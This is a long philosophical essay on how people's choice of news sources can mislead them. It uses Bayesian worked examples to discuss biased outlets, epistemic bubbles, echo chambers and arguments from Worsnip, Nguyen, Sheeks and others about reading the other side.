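A reader can correctly judge every article she sees and still be misled, because she never sees the ones that were filtered out. Worsnip illustrates this with an example adapted from White's *You just believe that because* (2010). You arrive at a party full of economics professors and ask several of them whether interest rates will go up this year. To your surprise, they all say yes, which would normally be good evidence. Then you learn that someone at the door asked every professor the same question, and led away and shot those who didn't say yes.

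The professors' agreement is now little or no evidence that rates will rise, because everyone left in the room would have said yes either way. None of them lied to you, and each may be an excellent judge of interest rates. The same is true of an alarming study in a newspaper that would have found one to print anyway.

You can sometimes still learn something after discounting the answers. If you know that 50 professors came and only 12 are left, you can work out that 38 didn't say yes, which is evidence against a rise. But you need to know both what the doorman asked and how many people he removed. A newspaper reader may be able to guess which stories the editors would rather not print, but she seldom knows how many they left out.

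### Filters that people build for themselves

The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that people could give themselves a belief they wanted by filtering what they read. Someone trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that this can't work for a person who responds properly to her evidence and remembers what she is doing.

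Suppose a reader picks a creationist book over a biology textbook. The book will contain facts that are hard to explain with evolution, but she expected that, so her present view should already allow for them. If the facts are less impressive than she expected, she should become more confident in evolution. Salow compares her to a juror who has heard only the prosecution. The case sounds damning, but the juror knew the prosecutor would choose incriminating facts, and so keeps an open mind until the defence has spoken.

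A one-sided diet therefore distorts beliefs only if the reader fails to allow for it. Salow accepts that readers often do fail, since people generally give too little weight to how their evidence was chosen. Readers may also forget that they chose it. A woman could ask a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular, and be pleased to hear it if she no longer remembers asking. Many information diets work like this. Someone who unfollowed a dozen people three years ago may have forgotten them by the time she notices that everyone in her feed agrees.

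People sometimes ignore a filter even when they can see it. *The Value of and Demand for Diverse News Sources* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2022) describes an experiment by Benjamin Enke (2020) in which participants saw only information consistent with their own first answer. Participants often behaved as if they had not thought about this selection at all, and did so more often when the problem required more complicated calculations.

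Readers can't allow for a slant they haven't noticed, so someone who unknowingly picks only agreeable sources may be responding reasonably to what she has read. Worsnip thinks she is still open to criticism for how she gathered her evidence, since she chose the sources. Readers like her are part of the reason Worsnip rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that we can assess only how people respond to their evidence and not how they gather it.

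### What a like-minded outlet is good for

Even so, the outlets on a reader's own side are sometimes the ones most worth reading, as an invented example shows.

A reader meets 100 claims and correctly thinks each is 80% likely to be true. A like-minded outlet generally supports the claims, but it has a 50% chance of reporting a decisive fact against each false one, and never reports one against a true claim. An opposing outlet generally casts doubt on the claims, but it has a 50% chance of reporting a decisive fact in favour of each true one, and never reports one in favour of a false claim.

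If she reads the like-minded outlet, she sees decisive facts against 10 of the 20 false claims. She rejects those 10 and accepts the other 90, of which 80 are true, so she is right about 90 claims instead of 80. If she reads the opposing outlet, she sees decisive support for 40 of the 80 true claims, which she would have accepted anyway. She also accepts the other 60, because 40 of them are true, so she is right about 80 claims, the same as if she had read nothing.

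Reading the opposing outlet does her no harm, as Good's theorem implies. It also brings her probabilities closer to the truth, reducing the average squared gap from 0.16 to 0.13. But the like-minded outlet reduces the gap to 0.09, and only that outlet can change her verdict on a claim.

In a 1985 paper on political advice, the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision-maker should sometimes prefer sources that lean her way, even if they are no easier to consult than others and she doesn't value their bias for its own sake. Myers (1998) applied the argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. She explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's can't. For example, a president should take notice when a general who has supported every previous war opposes the next one.

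The argument depends on the outlet printing the unwelcome facts. If it does, finding no report against a claim is also informative. It should raise the reader's confidence in the claim from 80% to 89%, because 80 of the 90 claims without a contrary report are true.

Now suppose that the editors suppress every such fact. The outlet will print nothing decisive against any of the 100 claims, so its silence carries no information and she should stay at 80%. If she still treats the silence as evidence, her confidence in every claim will rise to 89%. If she reads three such outlets and treats them as independent, she will double her odds three times, from 4 to 1 to 32 to 1, and end up 97% confident, but she will still be right about only 80 of the claims. She can't detect this entrenchment from her reading, because an outlet that suppressed a fact looks the same as one that never found it.

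If she thinks the editors are as likely to suppress such facts as to print them, silence from one outlet should raise her confidence only to 84%. To do better, she has to find out what the outlet leaves out, which she can't do by reading it more carefully.

### When the other side's outlet is worth reading

The reader in this example looks at one outlet, once. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2019) lets her keep reading for as long as she thinks it worthwhile. The outlets in that paper resemble the ones above. A right-wing outlet usually runs material that favours the right, and runs material that favours the left only if the evidence is conclusive.

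In the model, people should read only outlets on their own side when reading takes a fair amount of effort. When it takes little effort, moderates should read the opposing outlet, people who are surer of their views should read their own side's, and the surest should decide without reading anything.

The 2018 draft of the paper includes a case with at most two rounds of reading, simple enough to check why a moderate should cross over. Suppose a reader is 70% sure of each of 100 claims. If a decisive fact of the kind an outlet reports exists, each issue of that outlet has an 85% chance of carrying it. She gains a point for every correct verdict, loses one for every mistake, and loses 0.125 points for every issue she reads. She stops reading about a claim once she has seen a decisive fact.

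| What she reads about each claim | Right out of 100 | Issues read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One issue of the like-minded outlet | 95.5 | 100 | 78.5 |
| Up to two issues of the like-minded outlet | 99.3 | 174.5 | 76.8 |
| Up to two issues of the opposing outlet | 98.4 | 140.5 | 79.3 |

The opposing outlet does better because it can settle most claims quickly. Its first issue proves 59.5 of the 70 true claims on average, and she needn't read any more about those. Her confidence in the others falls to about 26%, so she reads a second issue and rejects whatever it doesn't prove. The like-minded outlet can only disprove claims, and since just 30 are false, she would usually have to read both issues. Reading the other side can confirm what you believe, because an outlet that dislikes a conclusion will scrutinise the evidence for it, and whatever it concedes is probably solid.

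The choice of outlet also affects how beliefs change over time. People who read their own side grow more confident as long as no contrary fact appears, and they may stop reading while still wrong. Che and Mierendorff call this an echo-chamber effect. Moderates who read the other side become less sure if nothing confirms their view. They eventually divide their time between both kinds of outlet and learn the truth in the long run. When mistakes have worse consequences, the opposing outlet appeals to more people.

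The best source for a reader also depends on what she expects to hear from other people. In an example from *Optimal News Bias with External Information* (Lorenzo Vidal and Richter, 2024), Ann thinks the left-wing policy is 60% likely to be the correct one. She can read one left-leaning or one right-leaning source before voting. On her own, she should pick the left-leaning source, which gives her a 68% chance of voting correctly, compared with 62% for the right-leaning one. But if she knows that her friend Bob will pass on news from a right-leaning source, she should choose a right-leaning source as well.

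If Bob's news favours the left, the voter will be so confident that neither source could change her vote. Her choice of source therefore matters only if Bob's news favours the right, which leaves her almost evenly divided, with a slight lean to the right. The right-leaning source is slightly better for this, giving her a 70.6% chance of voting correctly, compared with 70.0% for the other source. A model's recommendation can reverse because of a difference too small for a real reader to notice.

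Friends can also narrow the range of sources a person pays attention to. *Rationally Inattentive Echo Chambers* (2021) models people who divide limited attention between biased outlets and one another. A person who will act on her current view unless something changes her mind needs only the news that would change it. Her own side's outlet carries that news, and friends who share her view are looking out for it too. People can therefore end up paying attention only to their own side, even though they reason well and aren't seeking confirmation. Nobody in this model discredits outsiders, so the result is closer to an epistemic bubble than to an echo chamber in the strict sense.

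These models support like-minded reading only if outlets report decisive facts against their own side. There is some evidence that outlets occasionally do this, or at least that readers notice when they do. Che and Mierendorff cite a 2011 finding by Chiang and Knight that a newspaper's endorsement of a presidential candidate influenced people only when it went against the paper's usual leaning.

Choosing sources is harder when advisers can slant what they say. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) study a leader who can consult a loyal but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. If the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may do best to stop consulting the loyal one, because this keeps the informed adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader should replace the informed adviser instead.

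### How people choose when they can see the slant

Calford and Chakraborty tested how well 89 students at Purdue University handled openly one-sided information. In each round, a computer drew seven numbers between 1 and 100, and the students guessed the average of all seven after seeing three. For someone who sees 10, 20 and 30, the best guess is about 37, because the four unseen numbers will average about 50. Someone who overlooks the unseen numbers might answer 20.

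The students did surprisingly well. Of the 54 who saw three low or three high numbers often enough to be classified, 34 showed no consistent bias. Nine leaned towards the numbers they had seen, and 11 leaned the other way, as if a run of low numbers made high ones more likely. One-sided numbers made the guesses about two points less accurate, but the errors went in both directions.

In other sessions, 30 students saw one number and then chose whether to see two more from the lower half of the range, two from the upper half, or one from each. When all the options cost the same, about nine choices in ten produced a mixture of high and low numbers. Students were less likely to choose a mixture when it cost more, but about a fifth of their choices still produced one at the highest prices. Students who were worse at combining numbers chose mixtures more often, perhaps because they knew they needed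 the help.

Calford and Chakraborty conclude that media bias should be made more visible so that people can balance their information diets. The result is encouraging, but the task was much easier than reading the news. Nobody had an opinion about the numbers beforehand or wanted the average to be high. In the guessing rounds, the students saw a random selection of the numbers, so they didn't have to allow for an editor who hid the high ones. They also knew that exactly four numbers were missing.

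An experiment by Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2021) is closer to the example of the two outlets. As Calford and Chakraborty summarise it, people guessed the colour of a ball and could consult one of two computerised advisers with opposite biases. About as many people followed a mistaken rule of seeking confirmation as chose the adviser optimally. So even without politics, many people consult their own side for the wrong reason, and would presumably do so even when the other side was the better choice.

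### Judging a source by whether it agrees

Readers rarely know in advance how reliable an outlet is, so they have to judge it partly by what it reports. In *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (2018), Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow simulated people who reasoned well but didn't know how good their evidence was. Some judged the evidence by how things turned out, and others by whether it fitted what they already expected.

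It can be reasonable to judge a source by whether its claims fit what you already believe. If a stranger tells you that Paris is in Spain, you should trust him less about other things. The danger is that a reader may trust a source less because it contradicts her belief, and then use that distrust to dismiss the source's evidence against the same belief.

Suppose a reader is 95% sure that a claim is true. She thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be reliable, with 90% of its reports right, or worthless, with only half of them right. The newspaper then publishes ten separate investigations, all concluding that the claim is false.

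After the first report, her confidence in the claim should fall to 89%, and the probability that the paper is reliable to 22%. Suppose she then carries these two figures forward separately and repeats the calculation for each new report. By the fifth, she gives the paper about a 1% chance of being reliable. After all ten, she is still 81% sure of the claim, and further reports will hardly change that.

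A reader who updated correctly would be only 5% sure after the tenth. She would keep track of both questions together, including the possibility that the claim is false and the paper is reliable. That combination was unlikely at first, but it explains ten matching investigations far better than a worthless paper does. The first reader overlooks it because she judges the paper and the claim one at a time.

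The outcome depends heavily on how sure she was at the start. A reader who used the same faulty method but started at 80% would eventually change her mind, because her trust in the paper would recover once she began to doubt the claim. So adding an opposing newspaper to someone's reading may correct a moderate opinion but only convince a firm believer that the newspaper is unreliable.

### Mill's case for hearing opponents

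John Stuart Mill made the classic case for hearing the other side in *On Liberty* (1859). He was mainly arguing against silencing people, but his reasons also apply to readers who avoid opposing views. Someone who refuses to hear an opinion because she is sure it is false treats her own certainty as absolute certainty. The opinion may be true, or it may contain part of the truth that her view lacks.

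Mill thought people should listen to opposing views even if their own are entirely correct. Someone who knows only their own side of a case, he wrote, "knows little of that." He argued that a person who has never had to answer objections holds a true opinion as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it, and may even forget what it means.

He also insisted that she hear the objections from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from her own teachers, accompanied by their replies. This counts against reading sceptical arguments only in a scientist's book of rebuttals, which was the safer option for a layperson under Millar's rule.

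Mill's argument is strongest where a reader can understand the objections well enough to learn from them. He accepted that in mathematics all the argument is on one side. He also conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, and thought it mainly benefits calmer people listening to both sides. Field trials of cross-party reading can test this prediction about who gains from varied reading.

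### Worsnip's duty to diversify

Worsnip argues that people who follow the news have an obligation to read outlets whose politics differ from their own, because outlets on every side leave out facts that don't suit them. His argument doesn't depend on Mill's assumption that opponents may be right about politics. The obligation is partly moral, because people vote and act on what they read.

Worsnip distinguishes two ways an editor's values can affect what gets into the paper. An editor has to make a value judgment to decide whether two deaths in a local accident matter more than a hundred in a distant bombing. A reader may think the judgment is wrong, but Worsnip wouldn't call it biased. He would call it biased if the editor dropped a story because it was awkward for the paper's politics, even if those politics were right.

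Editors have reason to find many facts awkward. Someone who opposes government regulation on principle can consistently accept that humans are warming the planet, but then faces an unpleasant choice between liberty and safety. Doubting the warming, or not mentioning it, is more comfortable. Worsnip suspects something similar whenever an opinion writer concludes that every consideration favours their policy, for example that a sentencing law would deter crime, advance racial justice and restore faith in the police.

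His example from the left is British coverage of the vote to leave the European Union. Left-leaning papers gave great prominence to the pound's immediate crash but said much less about its later recovery, which they usually reported in the business pages. Right-wing papers left out material that made leaving look bad. Calford and Chakraborty use an example from the Iraq war that Gentzkow and Shapiro first discussed. After a battle in Samarra in 2003, Fox News began its report by saying that American forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis while fighting off ambushes. Al Jazeera's English website reported that commanders had no proof of that number, and that the only bodies in the city's hospital were those of civilians, including a child. Someone who read only one of these reports and believed all of it could still have a poor idea of what happened.

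Worsnip's argument requires only that each outlet omits enough to matter and that readers can't correct for the omissions, because they don't know how large they are. He doesn't claim that all outlets are equally biased. He suggests subscribing to the daily emails of a left-leaning and a right-leaning paper, such as the Guardian and The Times, and comparing them for two weeks. He predicts that readers will find few outright falsehoods in either, but will see each paper playing down news that doesn't suit it. He thinks that without a comparison like this, nobody is justified in feeling sure that their favourite paper is free of the problem.

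Reading only neutral outlets can also mislead people if those outlets give both sides equal space. Worsnip cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who blames public distrust of climate science partly on reports that set major findings against contrary opinions, however weak the evidence for those opinions.

If Worsnip is right about omissions, the advice from the outlet example reverses. Suppose that each outlet suppresses decisive facts against its own side but prints those that help it, and that the chances of finding one are the same as before. The number of claims the reader gets right then depends on what editors do:

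| What editors do with decisive facts | Reads the like-minded outlet | Reads the opposing outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Print those that hurt their own side | 90 out of 100 | 80 out of 100 |
| Suppress those and print the ones that help | 80 out of 100 | 90 out of 100 |

So Calvert and Worsnip disagree more about what editors do than about how to reason. Real outlets do some of each, and a reader who can't tell which she is dealing with has a good reason to read both kinds. Worsnip thinks she should split her reading between the two sides even if she reads no more news than before. If she can manage only one paper, she should at least start from its front page, because links from friends have been filtered by the editors, by her friends and sometimes by a platform's algorithm.

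### Rini's defence of trusting one's own side

The philosopher Regina Rini defended partisan trust in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* (2017). A reader can infer that a fellow party member shares many of her values. In her view, then, that person tends to get moral questions right, and so has shown better judgment than a stranger or an opponent. Rini concludes that it can be reasonable for the reader to give more credence to what that person says, including news. The argument applies equally to the left and the right.

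Worsnip first objects that a source isn't trustworthy just because it seems so to the reader. A racist who believes that black people constantly lie will find them untrustworthy by his own standards, but that doesn't make his distrust reasonable. Rini could answer that people have only their own judgment to go on. They do, but they can use it to check a newspaper's forecasts or documents without first deciding which party is right.

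His second objection is that sharing someone's values is a reason to trust them about values, but news is largely about facts. Rini anticipated this and replied that reporters also decide which facts matter, which depends on their values. Worsnip agrees, but points out that a reporter can be good at picking important stories without being good at finding out whether they are true.

This leaves a more modest version of Rini's view, that a busy reader should spend more time on her own side's outlets because they will cover what she considers important, but should not believe them more readily. Worsnip answers that those shared values also give the outlets a motive to omit what is inconvenient. Both points seem right. A reader who cares about housing might reasonably choose a paper that covers it in depth, but she would need another one to find out when her preferred housing policy had failed.

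### The exemption for unreliable sources

Worsnip's duty doesn't require anyone to read everything. A reader who is justified in believing that a source gets its facts wrong has a separate reason to leave it out. She can also choose the better representatives of the other side. But Worsnip thinks people overestimate how often the other side's outlets are factually wrong. He occasionally reads the Fox News website, which is on the other side for him, and rarely finds anything plainly false there. His complaints are mostly about its values and its choice of what to cover.

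An opposing source, like the persuader who attacked both true and false claims, helps a reader who believes whatever it prints only if it discredits more false claims than true ones. Suppose it prints genuine, decisive facts against 10 of the 20 false claims and bogus ones against some of the 80 true claims. The reader then benefits only if it discredits fewer than 10 of the true claims, or fewer than one in eight. A selective but accurate newspaper would easily pass this test, but a website that invents its stories would fail.

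The exemption is easy to abuse, because a partisan may judge outlets by her own beliefs, like the reader who cancelled the better of her two newspapers. Worsnip means to exclude her by requiring that she be justified, but she will think she is. His duty also conflicts with Millar's rule when a reputable opposing newspaper publishes an essay against a scientific consensus. A reader could follow both by reading the newspaper but skipping the essay, since she mostly needs the other side for news that her own side's outlets leave out.

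## When a filter becomes an epistemic bubble or an echo chamber

Someone who stops reading a newspaper may miss what it reports. She may also come to distrust it, so that its reports wouldn't change her mind even if she heard them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that these are different problems with different remedies.

### Leaving voices out and discrediting them

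Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as a social structure that covers the world inadequately because it omits relevant sources. The sources it includes may all be excellent. He imagines a social network of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics who share news about opera, ballet and avant-garde art. He would learn a lot from them, but might never hear that his country was sliding into fascism. A bubble can form without anyone intending it, because people choose friends they like and then rely on them for news.

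A bubble can also make people overconfident. Suppose someone who believes in the Paleo diet decides whom to trust about food by whether they believe in it too. Everyone she trusts will then agree that it is the best diet. Even if they all reached that view independently, their agreement is no better evidence than the agreement of the economists the doorman let into White's party. She may forget this because she chose them gradually and long ago.

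In an echo chamber, members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders. The community creates this gap by building up its members' credibility and by treating outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest. People must share certain core beliefs to belong, and those beliefs include reasons for the gap in trust.

Nguyen bases this account on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of Rush Limbaugh, the American conservative radio host. Limbaugh constantly attacked the "mainstream media" and gave listeners reasons to distrust anyone who disagreed with him, so their beliefs could survive frequent contact with opposing views. Finding that partisans often visit the other side's websites is therefore evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers.

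Outside criticism can even strengthen an echo chamber. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, and that these ghosts will call the group a cult to hide the truth. When outsiders do call it a cult, followers hear what their leader predicted and trust him more. Something similar happened after Edgar Welch took an assault rifle to the Washington pizzeria where children were supposedly being held captive. He found no captives and gave himself up. Members of the online forum where he had read the theory decided he was a paid actor, and took this as further evidence of a conspiracy.

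### Warning people in advance

In *Evidential Preemption* (2021), the philosopher Endre Begby studies speakers who warn their audience about what opponents will say. A critical reply, Butzer's *Against Evidential Preemption* (2024), gives the typical form of such a warning as "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p." Some speakers add that the opponents are dishonest, which Begby calls source discrediting. Others only mention the opposing view, which suggests that they have already considered and rejected it. Begby calls this neutralization.

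An invented example shows what discrediting can do. A listener is 80% sure that a supplement works, because she heard it on a podcast she likes. Then a doctor tells her that it doesn't. How far this should move her depends on when she thinks doctors would say such a thing:

| What she believes about doctors | Chance of a denial if it works | Chance of a denial if it doesn't | Her confidence after the denial |
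|---|---|---|---|
| They are honest and usually right | 20% | 90% | 47% |
| Drug companies pay them to attack every supplement | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Drug companies pay them mainly to attack supplements that work | 90% | 45% | 89% |

She applies Bayes' theorem correctly in every row. If the podcaster has persuaded her that drug companies worry mainly about supplements that work, each doctor who tries to correct her will make her more confident.

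The podcaster can't get this result just by predicting the denial. A correct prediction supports the person who made it only if it would have been less likely to come true had he been wrong. Doctors would also deny that a useless supplement works, so he could have predicted the denial either way. The followers of Nguyen's cult leader mistakenly count his correct prediction in his favor, even though outsiders would deny that the ghosts exist whether or not they did.

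Begby thinks neutralization can make it rational for a listener to disregard later evidence even if the speaker has given no reason to distrust its source. If she is justified in believing the speaker, she is normally also justified in assuming that he based his view on a large and representative sample of the evidence. If he mentions the opposing evidence and keeps his view, she can infer that the evidence doesn't refute it. She will also expect to encounter that evidence, and expected evidence usually changes people's beliefs less than surprising evidence does.

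Butzer replies that the warning adds nothing to the trust a speaker has already earned. If a stranger tells you it is 2 PM but warns that others may say 4 PM, you should trust her less than if she had given no warning. Begby excludes cases like this because people have no obvious motive to mislead each other about the time. But a passer-by who gave a similar warning about a Supreme Court ruling on abortion, where people do have obvious motives to mislead, would deserve no special trust either. If a professor of constitutional law gave the same warning, it could entitle you to dismiss what you later heard in a bar, but not what an equally eminent professor said.

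Butzer seems right. The argument about surprise also leaves out the fact that the listener first learns of the disagreement from the warning itself. The later evidence may have little effect, but only because the warning should already have made her less confident.

### Where a deliberate diet falls

The clearest way to classify an information diet is to see whether the reader believes an excluded source when it gets through. Katherine Furman (2022), in *Epistemic Bunkers*, recalls that Donald Trump's election in 2016 blindsided her because she had been getting all her American news from the New Yorker. She believed the result as soon as she heard it. Her reading had left out important information without teaching her to distrust it, so she had been in a bubble.

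Any source filter can create a bubble if what it leaves out matters. Turner (2023), in *Online Echo Chambers, Online Epistemic Bubbles, and Open-Mindedness*, gives the example of a Facebook user who adds only friends with the same politics. A reader who limits herself to one newspaper to save time can end up with similar gaps. But a short list of sources isn't a bubble if the sources left out would only have repeated those on the list.

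A diet comes closer to an echo chamber when the reader's reason for leaving sources out is also a reason to disbelieve them. A reader who filters for reliability usually has such a reason, and it may be a good one. If a website invents its stories, she should skip it and distrust it. The trouble starts when she and the people around her distrust sources for contradicting their core beliefs, and then take criticism from those sources as proof of bad faith. Peirce's friend did part of this when he condemned a newspaper's "fallacies" on the ground that free trade was true.

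Millar's rule also excludes material because of what it concludes, but laypeople can find out what most climate scientists think without first deciding whether those scientists are right.

Furman describes a third kind of enclosure, the epistemic bunker, which people build to feel or be safe in a hostile environment. She takes the idea from the fortified compounds that house aid workers in war zones. The compounds protect the workers but keep them from learning about the place they came to help. People in an epistemic bunker prefer to ask one another questions and believe one another's answers. Her examples include vaccine-hesitant French mothers who would trust a doctor recommended by a female friend or relative, and a neo-Nazi chatroom that required newcomers to send a photograph of their skin.

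A bunker is defined by its purpose, which is safety, so it can also be a bubble or an echo chamber. Taylor Swift fans who dismiss all criticism of her are in an echo chamber, but they aren't looking for safety. The French mothers had a bunker that let some outsiders in. Someone who leaves a social network because of death threats may build a bunker too, and telling her that she is missing other points of view wouldn't help. Nguyen thinks it is an intellectual vice to give up a wide range of sources for the comfort of an echo chamber. Furman thinks choosing a bunker is often understandable, though she accepts that its members lose useful information and may drift towards more extreme views. She proposes making the outside less hostile. In South Africa, many people at first suspected HIV testers of spreading the virus. Support groups helped overcome this suspicion, partly because they included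 confident young HIV-positive women who knew the medicine and belonged to the community.

### Whether enclosures are bad in themselves

In *Echo Chambers, Fake News, and Social Epistemology* (2021), Jennifer Lackey defines an echo chamber as an enclosed network that repeats and reinforces an opinion. She argues that such a network does no harm by itself and that its effect depends entirely on what goes into it. Critics often say that Trump put himself in an echo chamber by watching only Fox News and similar channels, but Lackey thinks the problem is that his source is unreliable, not that he has only one.

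Lackey answers two complaints about the structure. The first is that members hear too few points of view. Napolitano's survey of the debate, *Echo Chambers*, reports her reply that people have limited attention and may form more accurate beliefs by concentrating on a few well-chosen sources. The second is that members' opinions aren't independent, so their agreement proves little. Lackey replies that, unlike extra copies of one newspaper, people who pass on a story usually have some view about whether the source is trustworthy and watch for signs that it is wrong, so their agreement carries some weight.

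That reply addresses copying but not selection. The Paleo believer chose her friends because they agreed with her, however carefully they think before repeating a claim about diet. Lackey's argument about distrust is stronger. Nguyen himself says that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to believe that most people around him were corrupt and out to undermine his true beliefs. Members of an echo chamber might hold very similar beliefs about outsiders, and the difference is that he would have been right.

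Chris Ranalli and Finlay Malcom argued in 2023 that echo chambers are bad for their members even when they spread only truths, because they keep members from engaging with serious objections. Someone who has never met an objection has weaker reasons for her belief than she could have. Mill had a similar worry about true opinions that people hold as prejudices.

In *There is no fresh air*, Brian Carey and Elizabeth Ventham (2025) argue that nobody can live without echo chambers. They find four features in philosophers' definitions: a social group, a shared core belief, repetition that reinforces the belief, and a process that raises trust in those who share it and lowers trust in those who don't. A university chemistry department has all four. Its members believe in the value of science, reinforce that belief in their daily work, and may say that a student who rejects it has been watching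 untrustworthy videos. An LGBT group similarly distrusts people hostile to equality. Even the customers of a corner shop form an echo chamber, since they would laugh at a man who walked in and said that money isn't real.

Carey and Ventham think people need such groups because they can't reopen every question. They cite a 1944 American manual for wartime saboteurs, which recommends disrupting organisations by haggling over wording and reopening decisions made at the last meeting. A chemistry department would get little research done if it had to defend the scientific method every morning.

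The corner shop example stretches Nguyen's definition too far. Nguyen says that echo chambers discredit people solely because they are outsiders, but the shop's customers laugh at the man for what he said. They also don't think especially well of one another's judgment. The chemistry department is a better example, but its members can point to experiments that work. So the distinction still works for people who can tell earned distrust from automatic distrust. That is often hard from within the group, and Carey and Ventham would rather drop the term and ask directly when people should trust one another.

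### Sheeks's argument that nobody should stay

Meredith Sheeks (2022), in *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble*, accepts that a bubble might happen to endorse nothing but truths. She uses a neutral definition, on which a bubble is an enclosed group that repeats certain views while dissenting views are absent or ignored. She counts an echo chamber as a bubble that goes further, by drowning out dissent or discrediting its sources. Her argument covers both:

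1. It is rational to stay in a bubble only if you are justified in believing that it is reliable.
2. To be justified in believing this, you have to check, which requires seriously considering the views that the bubble excludes.
3. Seriously considering those views means leaving the bubble.
4. So you can't be justified in believing that a bubble is reliable while you stay in it, and it is never rational to stay.

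Sheeks argues that inspecting a bubble before joining doesn't help, because bubbles change. Its members might rightly accept human-caused climate change, then later start teaching that everyone in rural Southern Appalachia is an uneducated bigot. A member would then have to leave to find out whether the bubble was still reliable.

**Does an occasional outside check count as leaving?** Sheeks describes leaving in two ways, and neither supports her conclusion. In her main account, people are in a bubble when they and their community almost always aim to get their news from one-sided sources of the same kind. Aiming to get news from a source includes generally believing it until something proves it wrong. A conservative could spend a weekend seriously studying liberal arguments without giving liberal outlets that trust, and she would then have considered what her bubble excludes while still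 being in it. Step 3 would therefore be false.

In a note, however, Sheeks writes that someone who begins to question one of the bubble's claims and considers dissenting views leaves the bubble by doing so. This makes step 3 true, but it also makes leaving very easy. The conservative could leave on Saturday, find that her usual sources are reliable, and return on Monday justified in believing that they are.

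Her justification would weaken over time. Suppose she checks her sources and is 95% sure they are reliable, and that reliable sources have a 5% chance of going bad each year. If she never checks again, she should be about 90% sure after one year, 74% after five and 57% after ten. This gives her a reason to repeat the check, but not to stay outside permanently. Kreuder (2025), in *A Duty to Pop?*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the duty to hear other views with the duty to help people in need. Nobody can ever finish fulfilling either duty, so people have some choice about when to act on it. They may spend time on a like-minded social network if they engage with disagreement elsewhere.

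A reader can partly check a track record from inside, which counts against step 2. She can see whether her newspaper's forecasts come true, or whether it reported a court ruling accurately, without considering dissenting views. Furman learned from the 2016 election result that her reading had left something out, without first having to weigh the case for Trump.

But such checks mostly test what a source prints. Editors could suppress every unwelcome fact and still pass them all, and a reader will usually need another source to discover what they left out. The results of the checks also have to reach her in a form she accepts, and Welch's report from the pizzeria did not reach his forum that way. Sheeks is therefore right about coverage but goes too far in applying the same argument to accuracy.

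The argument may also rule out ordinary trust in experts. Someone who gets her medical information from doctors and health agencies will rarely hear a homeopath's case. By step 2, she can't be justified in relying on those sources until she has seriously considered homeopathy. If she is a layperson, doing so may make her beliefs less accurate. Nguyen points out that nobody can avoid this kind of reliance. A climate scientist who analyses ice cores still trusts statisticians, chemists and the programmers who wrote her software.

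Sheeks could reply that medicine isn't a bubble, because researchers have tested rival treatments instead of ignoring them. But the patient hasn't looked at those tests. If the researchers' work can still justify her trust, step 2 is false as it stands, because someone else can do the checking for her. Otherwise, the argument rules out nearly everything laypeople believe about medicine. The first answer is more plausible, but it is risky because Begby's speakers also suggest that they have considered the other side on their audience's behalf. So the patient needs some reason to think the checking took place, such as published trials that could have gone the other way.

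**Does staying need a justification that leaving doesn't?** Carey and Ventham accept that nobody can know a bubble is good without leaving it at least briefly. But they reject step 1, because they don't think a responsible person needs a justified belief about every bubble she is in. There are too many bubbles, and anyone who leaves one will still be inside others. Sheeks considers the worry that people who leave might see more false news, and answers that they can find out only by leaving. But people can often tell that something would harm them without trying it. For example, a reader who has kept honest records of how often one persuader misled her has some evidence about how often a similar one would.

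Sheeks's practical point still holds despite these objections. Real political bubbles combine opinions on climate, crime, abortion and economic policy, and are unlikely to be right about all of them. If a group had a 90% chance of being right on each of 20 unrelated questions, it would have only a 12% chance of being right on all 20. A reader might still do better with that group than with any other, since Sheeks allows that one bubble can be more reliable than another. But the reader has no reason to carry trust from one subject to the next. Someone who has been reliable about urban crime rates hasn't shown any understanding of international relations by doing so.

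### Why hearing an outside voice may not be enough

Nguyen thinks bubbles are easy to burst, because their members have no reason to distrust the missing sources and only need to hear them. Joey Pollock (2024), in *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance*, doubts this, because listeners need shared background to work out what a speaker means. "There is milk in the fridge" can mean that there is enough for a latte, or that a spill still needs wiping up. If a philosopher who also climbs posts that she has just solved a problem, her followers won't know whether she means a philosophical problem or a bouldering one.

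People in the same bubble usually share the background they need to understand one another, which outsiders often lack. Pollock concludes that someone who follows climate scientists on Twitter doesn't necessarily have access to what they say, because she may not understand it. On this view, bubbles are elastic, so people can gradually stretch them by learning how others think and talk, but can never leave them entirely.

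The argument seems strongest for short posts and specialist discussion. Newspaper journalists explain more because they write for strangers. Still, the argument shows a weakness in the weekend check, because a conservative who spends two days reading liberal writers may misunderstand them and feel reassured about their own views.

In an echo chamber, reading outsiders may not help even a careful reader who understands them. Nguyen imagines a teenager whose family and school have taught him to distrust everyone outside their group. He is curious and hard-working, so he looks up new sources, checks their reliability and rejects the ones that seem bad. But he judges them by what his family taught him, so the more he investigates, the more he trusts his family. If he had met the same sources before his family taught him, he would probably have rejected the teaching instead.

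His way out would be what Nguyen calls a social epistemic reboot. He would suspend his beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and start again by giving every source the same provisional trust. Someone leaving a bubble would have to do much less, since Sheeks says people can leave one without giving up any of their background assumptions. He also seems to have little reason to try a reboot, because he already has an explanation for everything outsiders say.

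Nguyen's real-life example is Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father groomed him to lead the movement. Almost everyone at Black's college shunned him, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust. Black eventually left the movement and spent years rebuilding his view of the world, partly by reading the mainstream news he had grown up distrusting.

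## How narrowly people choose their sources

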